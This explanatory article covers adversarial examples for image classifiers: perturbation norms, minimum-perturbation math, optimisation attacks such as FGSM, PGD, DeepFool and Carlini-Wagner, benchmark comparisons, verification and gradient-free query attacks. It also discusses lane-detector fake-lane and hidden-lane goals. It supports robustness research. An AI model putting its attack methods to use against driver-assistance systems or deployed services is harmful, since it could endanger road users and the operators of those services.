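# Small perturbations that flip a classifier's decision: optimisation-based adversarial examples and the lane-detection case

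## Scores, thresholds and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, usually in a way that a person would overlook or discount. In a typical case from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a neural network labels a photograph "whale", then labels it "turtle" after the pixels are changed slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations on simple spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation is effective for producing such inputs. Driver-assistance software uses related networks to find lane lines in camera images, and the steering depends on what they find.

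### From an image to a decision

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, where 0 here means black and 1 means white. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a score from these numbers, and its output changes, for example from "not a lane" to "lane", when the score reaches a value called the decision threshold. The margin is the difference between the score and the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs with a margin of zero. An attack on the classifier changes an image so that it crosses this boundary.

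Many networks pass the raw score s through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and output the result as a confidence between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.5, and large positive scores all become confidences just below 1. Margins below refer to the raw score.

With more than two categories, the network computes a score for each and picks the category with the highest. That score has to stay above the second-highest score rather than a fixed threshold. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the boundary as the set of points where the top two scores are equal.

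### Measuring a change

The perturbation is the difference between the changed image and the original, with one number per pixel. A norm reduces those numbers to a single size, and the choice of norm determines what counts as small. The three norms below measure size in different ways, but none measures how noticeable the change is to a person. The L2 norm is the perturbation's overall length, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so it suits faint changes spread over the whole image. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, so it suits a small, conspicuous mark. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same, but the name is still used.

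The minimum perturbation is the smallest change, under a stated norm, that moves an image across the decision boundary. A short formula gives it for a linear classifier, but nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks in general. A successful attack on a deep network gives only an upper bound on its size.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the image, w the weights and b the constant. It outputs "lane" when the score reaches the threshold t, so the margin is m = w·x + b − t. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image. An attacker therefore looks for the smallest δ for which w·δ cancels m.

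- Under the L2 norm, a perturbation of a given length moves the score furthest when it points along w (or directly against it). Length ε then buys a movement of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. The distance to the boundary is |m| / ‖w‖₂.
- Under the L-infinity norm, every pixel has the same allowance ε, and the attacker does best to spend all of it everywhere, brightening or darkening each pixel according to the sign of its weight. Each pixel contributes ε times the size of its weight. The total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, known as the L1 norm. The distance is |m| / ‖w‖₁.

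Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give both results. These perturbations end on the decision boundary, so an attack has to go slightly further, and DeepFool adds 2 per cent. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead doubles the L-infinity change, which gives the negative of the original score when the threshold is zero.

The same reasoning applies to linear classifiers with many categories. The distance to the boundary with each rival category is the gap between the two scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weights, and the smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary. The nearest boundary need not belong to the category with the second-highest score, because the weights of a lower-scoring rival may differ more from the winner's, so that a smaller perturbation closes the gap.

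### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 100 by 100 pixels and its weights each have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The weights have an L1 norm of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 and an L2 norm of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The threshold is a raw score of 0, which is a confidence of 0.5. The classifier labels two images "lane", one with higher confidence than the other.

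| | Confidence 0.62 | Confidence 0.993 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (raw score) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Minimum L-infinity perturbation (change per pixel) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Minimum L2 perturbation (overall length) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Minimum L0 perturbation (pixels changed) | at least 50 | at least 500 |

The L0 row follows because each pixel can change by at most 1 and so can move the score by at most 0.01.

An ordinary 8-bit image file records brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so the change of 0.005 that flips the first image shifts each pixel by only one or two steps. The second image needs about 13 steps per pixel, which is still only a twentieth of the range from black to white. In both cases, no single pixel has much effect on the score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculate that a change of ε in each of n pixels moves the score by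 εmn, where m is the average size of the weights, not a margin. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any pixel stays the same.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.005, the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005. The aligned change moves it by 0.5, which is 100 times as much. To flip even the less confident image, random noise would typically have to reach 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white, which would badly degrade the image.

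The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels, which reflects a general result. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for linear classifiers with d inputs, a change in a random direction has to be on the order of √d times as long as the minimum perturbation. They extended the result to boundaries with small enough curvature. They also showed that if an attacker can optimise only within a random selection of directions, amounting to 1 per cent of the dimensions, the required change is only about ten times the minimum. A classifier can therefore tolerate camera noise in every ordinary test and still have a boundary very close to most of its images.

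Because all the weights in the example have the same size, one perturbation is the smallest under both L2 and L-infinity, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that 100 pixels had weights of size 0.1 and the rest had weights of zero. The L2 norm of the weights would still be 1, so the L2 distance would not change. But the L1 norm would fall to 10, so the required change per pixel would rise tenfold, to 0.05 for the less confident image. A faint haze works in the original example because the weight is spread over many pixels.

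Trained linear classifiers also show the effect, but with larger perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of the images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. A shift of that size is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits easily.

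### What the margin does and does not predict

In the table, an image with ten times the margin needs a perturbation ten times as large. Images nearer the threshold therefore take smaller changes to flip, but even the second image, with 99.3 per cent confidence, flips after a modest change. The reported confidence is a misleading guide to the size of change needed. Measured in confidence, the second image is about four times as far from 0.5 as the first, but it needs a change ten times as large.

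Margins cannot be compared directly across models. Multiplying all the weights, the constant and the threshold by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any decision or the distance from any image to the decision boundary. That distance is the margin divided by the norm of the weights.

For deep networks, the link between margin and distance has to be tested empirically. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested it on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, using two standard collections of very small photographs. For each of 10,000 test images, they compared the gap between the two top scores with an estimate of the minimum L-infinity perturbation, obtained by running an attack. In most of the networks the two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of up to 0.86, so a low margin identified the fragile images. The link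 was weaker in two networks. It may not hold in ordinary networks, which lack that training. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a network can be so fragile that all its images lie close to the boundary, in which case the distance may distinguish little between them. Why training leaves networks in that state is still disputed.

### What the attacker can see

The formulas assume that the attacker knows w. More generally, a white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives how steeply the score rises or falls with each pixel. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and notes that researchers study this case mainly to test systems against the worst adversary they could face.

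An attacker with score-only access can submit inputs, called queries, and read the score for each, but cannot compute gradients. This restriction matters little against the linear classifier above, because the attacker can recover all the weights with 10,001 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel changed alone. An attacker with label-only access sees just the final decision. Most small changes leave the label the same, so the attacker learns something only near the boundary, where the label switches. NIST calls these two settings "score-based" and "decision-based" and classifies both as black-box attacks.

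### Lane detectors have more than one threshold

A lane detector computes many "lane" scores per image rather than one. *End-to-end Lane Detection through Differentiable Least-Squares Fitting* (Van Gansbeke, De Brabandere et al., 2019) describes the usual design as two steps, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to lane markings and further software fits a curve, such as a parabola, to those pixels. The network outputs a lane confidence map, an image in which each pixel holds a score for belonging to a lane line. In the Tesla detector that *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang et al., 2021) examined, the map measures 640 by 416 pixels, giving 266,240 scores per frame.

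The software then has to turn the map into lines, and designs do this in different ways. The network in *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018) also assigns each lane pixel to a particular lane. The system then converts the pixels to something like a view from above and fits a curve to each lane's pixels. *Evaluating Low-Resource Lane Following Algorithms for Compute-Constrained Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a simpler method, which uses a clustering algorithm to separate dense groups of points from stray ones and filters line segments by slope and length. Such thresholds predate neural networks and are still used without them. The camera pipeline in *Development of a Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps pixels whose colour saturation exceeds 30, removes specks, and fits a cubic curve to what remains.

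The *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) shows how the later steps can affect which lines are reported and what shape they take. Its software fits a straight line to a cluster of 6 to 16 points and a second-degree curve to a larger one, so a single extra point can change the shape of the reported line. It then keeps only the fitted line nearest to the vehicle's centre line on each side, regardless of confidence. A spurious line that got through the filters could therefore displace a real one just by lying closer to the car.

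"Lane" is therefore the result of several tests in a row, and the linear formula applies, at best, to one pixel of the map at a time. Counting points and discarding clusters are also hard to optimise through, because the result stays constant under most small changes and then jumps. Attackers commonly optimise a substitute function instead, called a surrogate objective, such as the summed confidence of the pixels along a desired line. A high value makes a reported lane more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

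A fake-lane attack makes the detector report a lane that does not exist, while a hidden-lane attack makes it miss a real one. To fake a lane, the attacker has to raise the scores of many pixels in an arrangement that passes every later test. To hide a lane, the attacker only has to make the line fail one test, although clear paint starts with large margins over a long stretch of road. The designer cannot guard against both attacks by moving a threshold, because raising it makes fake lanes harder to produce but real ones easier to hide. A car may follow a fake lane, and in the scenario that Jing and colleagues describe, this takes it into oncoming traffic. Hiding a lane instead removes the line the software was steering by.

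A detector can also report the right number of lanes in the wrong place. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), which concerns tampering with training data rather than with a finished model's input, lists making all lanes disappear, shifting them sideways by a fixed number of pixels, and rotating them as attack goals. A shifted or rotated lane can pass every test for being a lane, so the error can't be detected from any margin on the "lane or not" decision.

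## Finding the smallest perturbation with gradients

For a linear classifier, a single division gives the minimum perturbation. A deep network's score is a nonlinear function of the pixels, so the gradient at the original image is reliable only close to that image. An attacker with white-box access therefore computes the gradient, changes the image a little and computes the gradient again, often hundreds of times.

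### The problem as first posed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search as a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker has an image x with m pixels and picks a wrong label l. The task is to find the perturbation r that

minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where f(x + r) is the label that the network gives to the changed image. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white.

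Gradients cannot handle the condition on the label, which changes only in jumps. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss, a surrogate objective that falls as the network becomes more confident in l, and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The constant c sets how heavily the optimiser penalises the size of the perturbation. If c is too large, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attacker repeats the optimisation with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but neural network losses generally aren't, so the result is approximate.

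The perturbations were still small. For two small networks that read handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network. For AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit file.

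The method required a lot of computation because it ran a full optimisation for every value of c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed it at more than 50 seconds per image on a network for very small photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for generating adversarial examples during training.

### Fixing the size and maximising the error

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem around. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and tries to do as much damage as possible within it:

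x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct label, so the loss now rises as the network becomes less confident in the right answer. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which for a linear classifier with two categories is the optimal L-infinity change described earlier. For a deep network the method relies on one gradient, taken at the original image. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, FGSM was meant to be fast and not to find the smallest change.

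Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step it pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. According to *Perturbing the Phase* (2026), the Basic Iterative Method extended FGSM by repeating the gradient step, and PGD then added a random starting point within ε of the original image.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at a chosen ε, such as 8/255. That number can't be used to tell whether the remaining images would flip at 9/255 or only at 30/255, and the difference can matter a good deal when comparing networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. When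 they varied the permitted L2 perturbation, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking.

A fixed-budget attack can be turned into a search for the smallest perturbation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) doubled the budget ε after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one value that failed and one that worked. They then narrowed the gap by binary search, using ten runs in all.

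### DeepFool, step by step

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation directly and needs neither ε nor c. It treats the network as if it were linear, applies the linear formula, moves to where the boundary should be, and repeats from there. For a score s with threshold 0, each step is

r = −s(x) ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂²,

so the length of the step is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient.

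In a simple example, an "image" has only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, with no limits on their values, and the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1. The decision boundary is a circle of radius 1. The search starts at (2, 0), where the true distance to the boundary is 1. The gradient, (2x₁, 2x₂), points along the horizontal axis when x₂ = 0, so x₂ stays 0 throughout the search.

| Steps taken | x₁ | Score | Gradient length | Next step |
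|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| 3 | 1.0003 | 0.0006 | | |

The first step covers three quarters of the distance to the boundary, and the error then shrinks very quickly. But none of these points is across the boundary, because this score curves upwards and always lies above its straight-line estimate, so each step falls short. DeepFool's extra 2 per cent moves the point across. After three steps, it increases the total perturbation from 0.9997 to 1.0197, which is about 2 per cent longer than the true minimum and puts the final point at 0.980, inside the circle.

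The circle is an easy case because the gradient lies along the line to the nearest boundary point. Suppose instead that the score is x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, whose boundary is an ellipse, and the search starts at (2, 2). DeepFool moves to (1.76, 1.06), then (1.61, 0.70), and settles near (1.57, 0.62), which is 1.446 from the start before the overshoot. The nearest boundary point is (1.39, 0.72), at a distance of 1.419. DeepFool misses it because each step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps together may not give the shortest route from the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to reach the minimum.

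With more than two categories, DeepFool computes a gradient for each rival category at every step and heads for the boundary that looks nearest.

In the 2015 tests, DeepFool's perturbations were typically about a fifth as long as FGSM's and slightly shorter than those from Szegedy and colleagues' method. DeepFool took about one second per image on the small-photograph network mentioned above. The comparison was somewhat unfair to FGSM because it measured L2 length, while FGSM's perturbations suit L-infinity, and because it used a single ε for all images, large enough to flip 90 per cent of them.

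### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty approach and changed the loss. In the L2 version of their attack, the optimiser minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where δ is the perturbation, t is the label the attacker wants, and Zᵢ is the raw score for category i. The inner maximum is the lead that the strongest rival has over t. While that lead is positive, the attack hasn't succeeded and g pushes the image towards the boundary. With κ = 0, g becomes flat once t has caught up, and from then on the optimiser gains only by making the perturbation smaller. The more common cross-entropy loss lacks this stopping point and continues to reward extra confidence in t.

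Here c multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation's size, so a small c now favours a small perturbation. The circle example illustrates the search over c. The optimiser starts from (2, 0) and minimises (x₁ − 2)² + c · max(x₁² − 1, 0).

- With c = 0.5, the lowest value is at x₁ = 1.33. The score there is 0.78, so the attack fails.
- With c = 0.75, it is at 1.14, which also fails.
- With c = 1, it is at x₁ = 1, exactly on the boundary.

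A binary search would converge to c = 1. A larger c gives the same answer in this example because g is flat inside the circle. In a deep network, however, a large c can make the loss dominate the early steps and steer the optimiser to a part of the boundary farther away than necessary, so the attacker wants a c that is only just large enough.

The parameter κ, called the confidence, sets how far past the boundary the attack has to go. With κ = 0.5 in the same example, the optimiser continues until the score is −0.5, at x₁ = 0.71. The perturbation grows from 1 to 1.29, and c has to be at least 1.83. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that results with κ = 0 generally lie close to the decision boundary. This makes them suitable for measuring distance, but a slight further change to the image may restore the original classification.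 Carlini and Wagner used higher-confidence examples to test whether an attack computed on one network also works on another.

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies in that range for any w, and let the optimiser adjust w freely. This avoids clipping invalid values after each step. But tanh is nearly flat for large positive or negative w, so pixels that are almost black or white change slowly.

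*Feature Squeezing* (2017) summarises the other two versions, which handle norms that are harder to optimise. The L-infinity attack penalises changes above a limit τ and lowers τ until it can no longer find a solution. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixels that contribute least, and repeats until the remaining pixels are too few for the attack to succeed.

In 2016 these attacks succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried. They worked even on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The attacks were slow, however. Most implementations default to 10,000 optimisation steps and repeat them several times to find c.

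### Methods that adjust the radius

Several later methods dispense with c. DDN ("decoupling direction and norm"), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, uses a radius instead. At each step it moves the perturbation along the gradient, ignoring the gradient's length, and then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. If the perturbed image is across the boundary, the radius shrinks by a fixed percentage; otherwise it grows. In the circle example, a radius that starts at 0.9 and changes by 5 per cent would go to 0.945, 0.992 and 1.042, where the attack succeeds, then back to 0.990, and would continue to move above and below the true value of 1. In a network with many pixels, the perturbation also turns towards nearer parts of the boundary as the radius changes.

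FMN ("fast minimum-norm"), by Pintor and colleagues (2021), extends this idea to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius using DeepFool's straight-line distance estimate. It then gradually shrinks the adjustments to the radius, so the swings of up to 5 per cent in the example would die out.

Like DeepFool, Croce and Hein's FAB ("fast adaptive boundary", 2020) projects onto a straight-line estimate of the boundary, but its projection accounts for the limits on pixel values. It also pulls each new point back towards the original image, which counters the drift in the ellipse example.

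L0 needs a different approach because a count of changed pixels gives no gradient. The σ-zero attack (2024) replaces the count with a smooth sum in which each pixel contributes δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. This term is 0 for an unchanged pixel and nearly 1 for a clearly changed one. As it runs, the attack also sets changes below an adaptive threshold to zero.

### How the methods compare

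Each of these papers reported that its method beat the earlier ones, but the papers used different networks and different amounts of computation. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, with each forward pass (to compute the scores) and each backward pass (to compute gradients) counting as one.

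They scored each attack by its "optimality", which compares its perturbations with the smallest that any of the attacks found for each image. An attack scores 100 per cent if it matches the smallest perturbation on every image, and its score falls as its perturbations get larger. The table gives L2 results on the CIFAR-10 networks for one implementation of each attack. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, and here it is combined with the search over ε described above. Two of the networks had been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

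| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training (2019) | Gradient-masking defence | Adversarial training (2023) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
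| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

On the undefended network, every attack except DeepFool comes within a few points of the best known result. The attacks differ much more on the defended networks. DeepFool's low scores suggest that its "very small" perturbations of 2015 were often much larger than the minimum, even on an undefended network.

The results differed for other norms. On L0, σ-zero scored highest on CIFAR-10 with 98.4 per cent, ahead of FMN with 85.3. On L-infinity, the best attacks were two versions of APGD, at about 97.5 per cent. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but combined with a search over ε it beat the methods designed to minimise perturbation size. FGSM with the same kind of search reached 62.9 per cent.

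An attack's implementation can matter as much as its method. On the network adversarially trained in 2019, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2 in one software library and 44.8 in another. Nearly all of the top attacks normalised the gradient, so its length did not determine the step size, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

In a July 2026 benchmark, Scionis and colleagues combined attacks because no single attack is best on every image. They gave each combination 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image and kept the smallest perturbation found. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each. They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the usual standard, which runs two forms of APGD, FAB, and an attack that needs no gradients.

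With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. This measure favours the combinations somewhat, because Scionis and colleagues defined the best known result using the same pool of attacks they used to build them. The advantage was smaller on robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε, which is a more neutral test. Under L2, the combinations lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack measured 20.3 per cent but the combinations showed that robust accuracy was at most 15.5 per cent. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack remained ahead by 0.2 points.

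The choice of attacks had also changed by 2026. The pool did not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. It included DDN, but the selection procedure did not pick it for any of the L2 combinations, which used newer methods and a minimum-norm version of APGD. FMN was still selected under L-infinity, and σ-zero dominated under L0.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, because a smaller one may exist. A failed attack gives no bound. More computation can only lower the estimate, so Scionis and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping if a new defence already looks weaker than an established one after 4,000 passes, since further passes cannot make it look stronger. This holds for the measured values, but the established defence's estimate is also an upper bound, and a better attack might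 lower it.

A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation up to some size. In the circle example, the gradient has length 2‖x‖₂, which is at most 2(2 + r) within a distance r of the starting point. The score starts at 3, so it can't reach 0 as long as 2(2 + r)r is less than 3. This proves that the boundary is at least 0.58 away, and DeepFool's result shows that it is at most 1.02 away. The lower bound is loose because the proof assumes the steepest slope applies all the way. A more careful argument gives the exact distance. Any point within r of (2, 0) has x₁ of at least 2 − r, so the score stays above 0 for r below 1, and the minimum is therefore exactly 1.

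Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to networks. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative (off) and pass it on unchanged otherwise (on). When the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the linear formula gives the distance. An exact verifier has to account for every pattern that can occur in the region around the image. With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, but a solver can rule out many at once by proving that a unit stays on, or stays off, throughout the region.

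This limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and they verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in work first released the same year, handled some networks with more than 100,000 units because few of those units could switch under small perturbations. The number of units that can switch is therefore a better guide to feasibility than the total. It grows with the size of the perturbation and is higher after ordinary training, which does nothing to limit it. For the large ImageNet networks in the 2026 benchmark, Scionis and colleagues report only distances found by attacks.

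Faster verifiers are inexact. For each unit, they calculate a range that must contain its output, and they pass these ranges from layer to layer. This gives a true lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, but the error builds up with each layer, so the bound may be far below the actual size.

The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), is an estimate without a proof. It is calculated by sampling slopes around an image, estimating the steepest one, and deriving a distance in much the same way as the 0.58 above. On average, the L2 perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found were close in size to this score, which is some evidence that the attack was near the minimum. But if the sample misses the steepest slope, the score will be too high, so it can't certify a network.

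### When the gradient misleads the attack

A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. The network then looks robust in tests, but the small perturbations still exist.

The simplest cause of this is saturation. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the confidence. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the more confident image had a raw score of 5, which gives a slope of 0.007. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the raw score to 50 and shrinks the slope to about 2 × 10⁻²². In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence then rounds to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. An attack that follows the gradient of the confidence has no direction to move in and reports failure, while one that follows the raw score is unaffected.

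Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, dividing the raw scores by a large constant during training. In normal use the scores are not divided, so they are very large and the confidences saturate. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the raw scores instead of the confidences, which largely explains why the defence stopped 99.5 per cent of earlier attacks but none of theirs.

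In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described, besides vanishing gradients, defences that include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, and defences that add randomness, so that the gradient changes each time it is computed. Seven of the nine recent defences they studied depended on such effects, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. They used a smooth approximation to compute gradients through steps that had no useful gradient, and averaged gradients over many random draws when a defence added randomness.

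The gradient-masking column in the table shows how misleading this can be. The network in that column uses a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which activations are kept, so the score changes abruptly and its gradient is informative only very close to the image. DeepFool and FAB scored about 1 per cent on this network, while APGD scored 92.8 per cent. This is probably because DeepFool and FAB use the length of the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, whereas APGD uses mainly its direction and tries many steps.

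A common check on an attack is to allow perturbations of unlimited size. The attack should then succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image, and Cinà and colleagues treat a lower success rate as a sign that something is wrong with the attack. DeepFool passed this check on the k-winners-take-all network. It flipped the network's decision on every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary, so someone who ran only DeepFool would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

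Running several attacks helps only if they don't all depend on the same gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, which uses only gradient-based attacks, does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly for this reason, since it changes patches of the image at random and uses only the classifier's resulting scores.

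## Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to work out from the model's outputs how to change the image. Whether the model returns scores or only labels, the main constraint is the number of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, noted that Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400. Services also limit how fast a user can send images. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reported that Google's service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, and added that a system could treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud.

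### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

Finite-difference estimation replaces the gradient with measurements. The attacker raises one pixel slightly and reads the score, then lowers it by the same amount and reads the score again. For pixel i, the estimated slope is

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f is the function the attacker wants to optimise, h is a small number and eᵢ is a change of 1 to pixel i alone. In the circle example, where the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1, take the point (2, 0) and h = 0.1. The two scores along x₁ are 3.41 and 2.61, which gives a slope of 4, the exact value. Comparing 3.41 with the original score of 3 would give 4.1. That shortcut saves almost half the queries, but it is less accurate when the score curves.

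Estimating a gradient from queries is slow because images have so many pixels. A greyscale image of 1280 by 960 has 1,228,800 pixels, so one gradient takes 2,457,600 queries, two per pixel. That takes about 28 days at one query a second, or nearly 23 hours at 1,800 a minute. The attacker has to repeat these queries at every step, and a colour image triples their number because it has three values per pixel. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one backward pass through the network.

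Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced ZOO ("zeroth order optimisation"), which uses this formula but never estimates a full gradient. It minimises a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss that uses the logarithms of the reported confidences, since the attacker can't see the raw scores. At each step it picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those values.

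ZOO also reduces the number of values it searches over. The network under attack, Inception-v3, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO instead adjusts a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size before adding it to the image. This smaller perturbation has 3,072 values, so a full gradient would take 6,144 queries. On the 1280 by 960 greyscale image, the same grid has 1,024 values, each controlling a block of roughly 40 by 30 pixels. A full gradient then takes 2,048 queries, or 34 minutes at one a second, which is 1,200 times fewer than a gradient over every pixel.

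A coarse grid can't reproduce most perturbations, so the search will usually miss the smallest one. If the grid's 3,072 directions were chosen at random from the full 268,203, Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that the required perturbation would be about √(268,203/3,072), or nine times, as long as the minimum. ZOO's perturbations were only about three times as long as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, with an average L2 length of 1.20 against 0.37. The comparison slightly favours ZOO because its average leaves out the 11 per cent of images on which it failed. Even so, the result suggests that the network is more sensitive to smooth, coarse patterns than to random ones.

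ZOO still made up to 384,000 queries per image. It ran for up to 1,500 steps, which Chen and colleagues count as 192,000 gradient evaluations, and each evaluation takes two queries. Making the network give a particular wrong label, chosen in advance, was harder. ZOO needed 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries, to make it label a picture of a bagel "grand piano". For this image, ZOO started on the coarse grid, refined it twice, and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. Without the gradual refinement, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 steps.

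### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all the pixels at once. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁ to uₙ, adds and subtracts each one, and computes

g ≈ 1/(2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where P is the confidence in the label the attacker wants and σ is a small number. Each bracket measures how steeply the confidence rises along one pattern. Patterns that raise it get a positive weight and patterns that lower it a negative one, so the sum tends to point along the gradient. The attack then takes a PGD step with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

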